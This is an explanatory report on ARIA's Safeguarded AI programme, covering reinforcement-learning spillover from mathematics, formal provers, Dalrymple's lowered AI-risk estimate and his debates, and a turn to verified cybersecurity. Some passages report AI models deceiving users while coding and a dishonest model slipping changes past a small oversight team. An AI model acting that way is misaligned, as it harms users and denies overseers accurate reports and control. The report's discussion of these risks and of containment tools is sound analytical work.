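How a model learns mathematics strongly affects whether it also gets better at other things. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 models whose weights anyone can download. Most of those that did well at mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other fields, but models trained by reinforcement learning carried them over much more consistently than models trained to imitate worked solutions.

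Since these models differed in many other ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, only on mathematics. One copy learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. Two others learned to imitate a larger model's solutions. The larger model generated one set of solutions with its extended "thinking" mode on and the other with it off. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

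| Test | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, thinking on | Imitation, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 | 16.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 | 23.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 48.7 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 | 41.4 |

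The programming scores matter most for spillover. Reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised them by about 11 points, while imitation lowered them by 6 to 8. The planning scores are harder to interpret because they rose more than sixfold under every method, more than better mathematics could plausibly explain. Perhaps the original model often failed to answer in the expected form and any training fixed that. If so, some of the other gains may have the same cause.

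Huan and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning changed the model's internal representations less than imitation did. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning mainly shifted the use of logical words such as "but" and "so", while imitation also shifted many words unrelated to the task. This fits the idea that reinforcement learning strengthens general habits of reasoning and leaves the rest of the model mostly unchanged.

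Developers of provers also use reinforcement learning, so the result is some evidence for spillover. But these models solved ordinary problems in natural language and were rewarded only for the final answer. A model trained on Lean proofs might mostly learn tricks useful only in Lean. Or it might improve more at programming, because a Lean proof is itself a kind of code. A direct test would train two copies of a general model for the same length of time, one with rewards from Lean and one with rewards for final answers, and compare them on programming and agent tasks. Without such a test, spillover from formal proofs is plausible but not established.

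### Would companies have done it anyway?

AI companies were building provers well before ARIA offered them tools. In April 2025, the month in which ARIA opened its competition for a secret one, the Chinese company DeepSeek published *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025). The *deepseek prover v2 overview* explains how DeepSeek made the training data:

1. A general model, DeepSeek-V3, writes a plan for a proof in ordinary language, along with a skeleton of the proof in Lean. The skeleton breaks the theorem into smaller claims and marks each missing proof with "sorry".
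2. A much smaller prover tries to fill every gap.
3. If it succeeds and Lean accepts the whole proof, DeepSeek keeps the example and pairs the proof with the original plan. It discards everything else.

DeepSeek then trained one model to do both the informal planning and the formal proof, and continued its training with reinforcement learning. Early in that stage, the model also lost reward if its proof departed from the planned structure.

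The finished prover solved 88.9% of the test problems in MiniF2F, a collection of mostly school-level competition problems, with up to 8,192 attempts at each. So many attempts are useful only with a checker that can discard the failures and keep a proof that works. On PutnamBench, a set of university competition problems, the prover solved 47 of 658. *Goedel-Prover-V2* later raised that record to 86, with a model about a twentieth of the size and at most 184 attempts per problem.

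Google DeepMind had its own prover, AlphaProof. In November 2025, the month of Dalrymple's interview, Hubert and colleagues described in *Nature* how it had used reinforcement learning to reach olympiad level in formal mathematics. AlphaProof was part of a system that had met the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

*Seed-Prover 1.5*, from the following month, suggests why companies might still have hesitated. Models were far better at proofs in ordinary language than at formal ones, and Seed-Prover's developers asked whether formal proving was still worth pursuing. They concluded that it was, and that training had narrowed the gap between the two kinds of proof at undergraduate and graduate level.

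A year later, in December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that any space that matches the four-dimensional sphere under continuous maps also matches it under smooth ones, so one exception refutes it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that Lean accepted a proof that an exception exists, with no step left unproved and no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones.

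OpenAI's model had found two proofs. The mathematician Kim Morrison had helped develop the theory behind one, but the Lean proof formalized the other. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) joked that the unchecked proof might therefore be nonsense, and invited readers to have their own AIs contribute to an open project to check it.

In the same week, Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from 1984, predicts the statistics of class groups, which measure how badly unique factorisation into primes fails in a number system. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) credits the work to Cogentic, a system of many AI agents. According to *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Cogentic ran on an internal version of Gemini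 4 and also wrote the main theorems and their proofs in Lean from start to finish. One mathematician, Carlo Pagano, worked with the agents.

Dalrymple was therefore right about proof search. About a year after the interview, and without TA2 Machine Learning, companies had AI that could write machine-checked proofs of new mathematics. It is not yet known whether his forecast will hold for the other skills the programme needed. These results are not evidence that AI can build a model of a power grid that engineers can audit, because the definitions in pure mathematics are already precise. So far, proofs have advanced ahead of world-models, as Dickson's doubts suggested.

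ARIA's tools cannot have contributed to these results. Both companies used Lean, and in July 2026 Dalrymple said that the work on world-modelling was still all theory, with usable tools due at the end of 2027. The evidence so far therefore supports the reply that companies would do it anyway.

It is unclear whether training on proofs has already sped up AI in general, because a finished proof doesn't show how a model learned to write it, and OpenAI has not named its model. General reasoning may have improved for other reasons and made models better at writing proofs, much as DeepSeek relied on a general model to plan its proofs. In that case, better checkers would add little to AI in general. Or training with Lean may have improved both general reasoning and proof-writing, and better checkers would then speed up AI further.

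ARIA could make the most difference where companies don't yet have a good checker. They already have Lean for pure mathematics and much of software. Ammann's thesis focuses on systems that change continuously, involve chance, or combine software with physical machinery, such as aircraft, medical devices and power grids. If ARIA succeeds, companies will be able to train general models to plan and control such systems, with rewards about as reliable as those Lean provides for mathematics. Dalrymple's "by default" claim is least convincing in these fields, which are also where the gatekeeper most needs the tools.

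## 2026: a lower estimate of the risk, a new director and a turn to cybersecurity

In January 2026, Dalrymple cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he gave the lower figure even assuming no further progress on alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals people intend. He was speaking for himself, not for ARIA, but he still ran the programme, and anyone who expects more capable AI to behave better has less reason to fear speeding it up.

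Dalrymple explained his reasons in two online dialogues, published under his nickname, davidad. In *Dialogue*, he and Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects that organise people to slow AI progress, argued over whether AI has learned what goodness is. In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, he and Vals, the pseudonym of a board member of the French Centre for AI Safety, spent more time on what follows in practice. Dalrymple told Vals that even a risk of 5–8% was unacceptable.

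### Why he expects AI to improve itself for the better

Dalrymple had changed his mind before. Around 2012 he wasn't worried about AI, because he thought a mind superior to ours in every field would also be superior in morality. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program that had learned to play Go, beat the champion Lee Sedol. Dalrymple concluded that an AI could become a dangerous strategist without learning anything about right and wrong. He designed the gatekeeper while he held this view.

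Language models brought him most of the way back. He now thinks that goodness is a "natural abstraction", a term he learned from the researcher John Wentworth for a concept that very different minds would all arrive at because it captures a real pattern. Dalrymple compares it to integration in mathematics, for which he would expect aliens to have mostly the same methods as us.

A program trained from scratch to win a game never needs the concept of goodness, but a language model starts by learning from an enormous amount of human writing. Dalrymple thinks the most efficient way for it to become a capable strategist is to learn nearly all human concepts and make them more coherent. He thinks the leading models came to understand goodness this way at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, though they don't yet act on it reliably.

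Dalrymple expects the remaining progress to come from self-improvement. Models already generate training data for their successors and reward other models' answers. He regards this as a kind of self-reflection that should make the concept clearer with each round. He says current models are in the right "basin", like a ball on the side of a bowl that has yet to roll to the bottom.

His evidence is thin for such a large claim. He compares o3, which OpenAI trained heavily with verifiable rewards, unfavourably with Opus 4.5, whose training relied more on feedback from AI. But two models from different companies differ in many other ways. He also cites research on emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave in one narrow way makes it behave worse in general, and infers that good behaviour can spread too. He relies mostly on long conversations with the models. He thinks that question-and-answer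 benchmarks cannot measure a model's grasp of goodness, and that a person with more than 1,000 hours of experience can judge a new model in about two hours.

### What his critics said

Alfour objected that Claude Opus regularly deceived him, in conversation and when writing code, and that giving it more power would go terribly. Dalrymple agreed that models often deceive their users. He compared them to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in an exam. He blamed the deception on hostile instructions and the way companies train models to code.

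That may explain the deception, but it weakens his forecast. Dalrymple defines the basin by where a model would end up through self-reflection, without outside interference. AI companies interfere constantly, including through the training he blames. So even if he is right about the basin, companies may keep pushing their models out of it.

Alfour also doubted that there was a single concept to learn. He said that if morality were like integration, people would by now have agreed on a definition and settled whole classes of moral problems. Dalrymple replied that people could calculate the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined an integral, and pointed to the rule of law and animal welfare as examples of moral progress. He predicted that much of the confusion over classic moral dilemmas would be cleared up by 2032. Alfour thought it irresponsible to bet humanity's future on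 something so far from present experience.

They disagreed most sharply about the conversations. Alfour argued that anyone, however intelligent, who spends that long with a model gradually takes on its associations and tastes. Dalrymple largely accepted this. He said he would have stayed away from language models if his "epistemic integrity" had been his priority, and that some people should avoid them as a safeguard. When Dalrymple later recommended learning to spot ever subtler deceptions, Alfour answered that a person who stops finding them may only have reached the limit of what he can detect. Dalrymple said he still found some every day.

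A reader on LessWrong argued that either Dalrymple is right and researchers have more or less solved the technical side of alignment, or he is wrong and language models have persuaded an expert on AI risk to trust them with their own improvement, which would be alarming in itself. Others in that discussion suggested that the models' good behaviour is real evidence but that Dalrymple reads too much into it.

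None of his evidence comes from superhuman systems, which matter most. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. A commenter on the dialogue with Alfour wrote that a model may know what good means and not care about it.

### What this does to the dual-use question

Dalrymple now counts some gains in general AI capability as benefits, though someone who thinks advanced AI is likely to be disastrous would count every gain as a harm. He told Alfour that the balance of benefits and harms favours letting capabilities grow, including the capability for self-improvement, "whereas it did not last year". By his own account, then, this view cannot explain why he gave up on TA2 Machine Learning in 2025.

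In the game model from his 2024 thesis, racing beats cooperating with a safe rival when the risk of an "accident" is below about 34%. A 5–8% risk of human extinction would be far below that threshold, but the two numbers are only loosely comparable because the model's "accident" is not the same as extinction.

Dalrymple is no less worried about misuse. He told Vals that anyone can already get the methods for training reasoning models, and that these methods are close to producing very dangerous capabilities in hacking and biology. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been better, but a pause now would leave the world exposed. He wants well-behaved, very capable AI as soon as possible so that it can, for example, rewrite all critical software with proofs of correctness.

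Someone who thinks alignment is unsolved can still want power stations to run on software that attackers cannot break into, so the case for verified software doesn't depend on his optimism. Only the case for faster AI development in general depends on AI turning out good, which is the claim his critics find hardest to accept.

### A new director and a new thesis

ARIA announced in *Term-limited by design* (30 April 2026) that Dalrymple had handed over to Nora Ammann after almost three years. ARIA's directors typically serve for three. ARIA says on its programme page that Dalrymple decided to become Technical Advisor, and that Ammann had effectively been running the programme alongside him. ARIA does not mention his views on extinction risk in either announcement.

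ARIA also dropped the second phase of TA3 Applications, which would have funded AI for physical systems such as power grids. This phase was meant to demonstrate a safer way of selling access to AI, by giving customers systems with guarantees for particular jobs instead of a general chatbot that answers almost anything. This could reduce misuse only if dangerous models were not openly available, but ARIA had concluded that they would be.

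Projects from the first phase could finish. In one of them, a team led by the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described.

Ammann's new thesis, published in May 2026, starts from the gap between how fast AI can write software and how fast people can check it. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own, a job that would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If people check such code at the old speed, they will either let mistakes through or leave useful software unused.

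She also writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. Dalrymple had come to a similar conclusion. He told Vals that he had argued for international governance at the 2023 Bletchley summit but now saw little hope for it, because governments had lost interest and because openly available models and China's progress in making chips had made the spread of the technology unavoidable.

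The programme now has two technical areas, TA1 Tooling and TA2 Applications. The most ambitious part of TA1 is still the common language for models of different systems. Ammann compares it to the relational model of 1970, on which most database software is still based, except that the heaviest users would be AI agents. The infrastructure would work like a database that accepts a change only if it comes with a valid proof, so agents could build on each other's results without rechecking them. The theory is still unfinished, and ARIA's *Funded projects* lists some of the theory projects as closed and others as active.

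### More openness and more reliance on AI

The rules about who may have what changed a great deal between the two plans.

| | Plans of 2024 and 2025 | Plans of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Show that gatekeepers work, so that others adopt them | Make society resilient to AI that others build and release |
| AI that finds proofs | One non-profit trains it in secret | Teams use the best general models available |
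| Tools | Open source by default | Open source or permissively licensed by default |
| Applications | Teams get the secret models' results only after a review | Teams own what they build but must publish specifications and proofs |
| Control over release | A board whose sole mission is to serve humanity | No equivalent |

In the call for TA2 Machine Learning, ARIA (2025) justified its strict governance partly by "potential externalities", meaning harm to people outside the project. The new thesis mentions externalities only as a research question for the social scientists in TA1.4. Ammann lists open questions about the reliability of AI, the pace of progress, the programme's legacy and what should come next, but none is about whether the toolkit could help attackers or speed up AI in general. ARIA asks applicants for cybersecurity funding to identify major ethical, legal and regulatory risks,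 and it screens them for risks to national security, but these checks cover individual projects and not the tools.

Ammann is more open in the thesis about another uncertainty. Like Dalrymple, she says AI need not be "blindly trusted", but she adds that its usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable it is. She leaves open whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030".

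This matters because AI also helps to write the specifications, where a proof checker offers no protection. In 2024, Dalrymple wanted people to audit every change proposed by a roughly human-level assistant. In Ammann's plan, a small team steers a much larger fleet of agents, and the interface directs the team's attention where it is most needed. A dishonest model would then have many more chances to get something past the team. Dalrymple expects self-improvement to make models more honest, whereas Ammann considers it an open question whether today's alignment methods will still work on much more capable models.

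### From a firewall to a helicopter

The turn to cybersecurity began when Dalrymple, in the November 2025 interview with ARIA, proposed a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once sent their data over dedicated wires. Many of these systems now use the internet, where attackers can reach them, and AI lets more people mount sophisticated attacks.

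His precedent was HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. Kathleen Fisher led it, and she is now ARIA's chief executive. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, discuss two pieces of verified software that made such work practical:

- **seL4** is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs can reach. Its designers proved that it does exactly what its specification says. This rules out several common memory errors and guarantees that programs cannot read or alter data without permission.
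- **CompCert** is a compiler, which translates programs from the language C into instructions for a processor. Its proof shows that the translation behaves like the original, so the compiler cannot introduce an exploitable bug of its own.

HACMS then put verified software into real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and let skilled attackers try to break into them. According to Ammann, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attack. This was more informative than an ordinary test because the proofs already covered every case within their assumptions, so the attackers were in effect testing the assumptions. But the attacks took place about a decade ago, without today's AI, and the result is better evidence about the verified components than about everything else on board.

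The drawback was the labour required, which ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals puts at about 27 person-years for the 9,300 lines of code verified in seL4. At that rate, a team of four would verify about 1,700 lines in the fifteen months that the new projects can last. ARIA is betting that AI will make this far faster. It cites a 2025 benchmark of 12,504 specifications, on which off-the-shelf language models wrote provably correct programs for 82% of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification. They succeeded on 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean.

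Fisher and colleagues also attribute the earlier successes to developers writing the code and its proof together instead of verifying existing code. Critical infrastructure runs on a lot of old code that operators cannot easily replace or switch off. ARIA therefore favours components that operators can add in front of an old system, as they would a firewall.

### What ARIA is paying for

ARIA offered £20 million for three to six "blue teams", which build and verify software, and one independent "red team", which attacks it. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building, one of attack and one of review. The red team can watch the blue teams work throughout, so it knows more than most real attackers would. The call allows up to £200,000 per cycle for computing, or up to £1.4 million over seven cycles, which is about half of a typical £3 million grant.

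One suggested target, which resembles Dalrymple's firewall, is the software that decides which devices on a private network may connect to each other. The team would have to prove that only authorised devices can find and reach the others, even after somebody loses access. The proof would assume that the system that issues identities works properly, so it would not protect against someone who obtained a valid identity by deception.

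Two other targets apply the gatekeeper idea to AI agents. One would guarantee that every output of an AI system passes through a fixed series of checks before it has any effect. The other would confine an agent to the tools and files it has permission to use, even if an attacker takes control of it. Neither requires a model of the world outside the computer, which makes them much more feasible than the original gatekeeper. They also guarantee less, because a proof that all outputs are checked doesn't show that the checks catch harmful ones.

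ARIA later chose eight projects and gave them £22 million, more than planned. ARIA says the projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. It kept the competition open, and Innovate UK Business Connect listed 31 October 2026 as the next deadline. The first cycle was due to run from 1 September to late October, but ARIA's programme page lists no red-team results yet.

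### Do verification tools favour defenders?

Attackers currently have the advantage because they need only one way in, while defenders have to close every one. ARIA argues that this results from how people build software and could change. If a proof shows that a program can behave only as intended, an attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit.

ARIA makes this claim only for "pure cyber", meaning attacks that work entirely by sending data to running code. This excludes tricking employees, badly configured systems, tampering by suppliers and physical leaks from hardware. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of attacks worldwide, so even complete success would leave most of the problem, and some attackers would switch to the other methods. Proofs about a program also don't cover the layers beneath it, so those must be verified too. That is hard when the only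 full description of a processor's behaviour is hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose.

A failed proof can point an attacker to a flaw, but attackers have other ways to find flaws. ARIA notes that Claude Opus 4.6, a general-purpose model, discovered 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks. Defenders have no good substitute for a proof when they want to know that no flaw of a certain kind remains. Better verification tools should therefore help defenders more than attackers.

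Teams must publish their specifications and proofs, which lets attackers see what the guarantees don't cover. The rule is probably still worthwhile, because customers have no other way to judge what a proof covers, and outside experts can find a bad assumption before an attacker exploits it.

Timing is a bigger problem. An attacker can use a flaw on the day he finds it, but a defender has to specify the software, prove it correct and persuade operators to install it before it protects anyone. If training with ARIA's tools made general models better at reasoning about code, attackers with access to those models could use the improvement at once, while hospitals and water companies were still running their old software.
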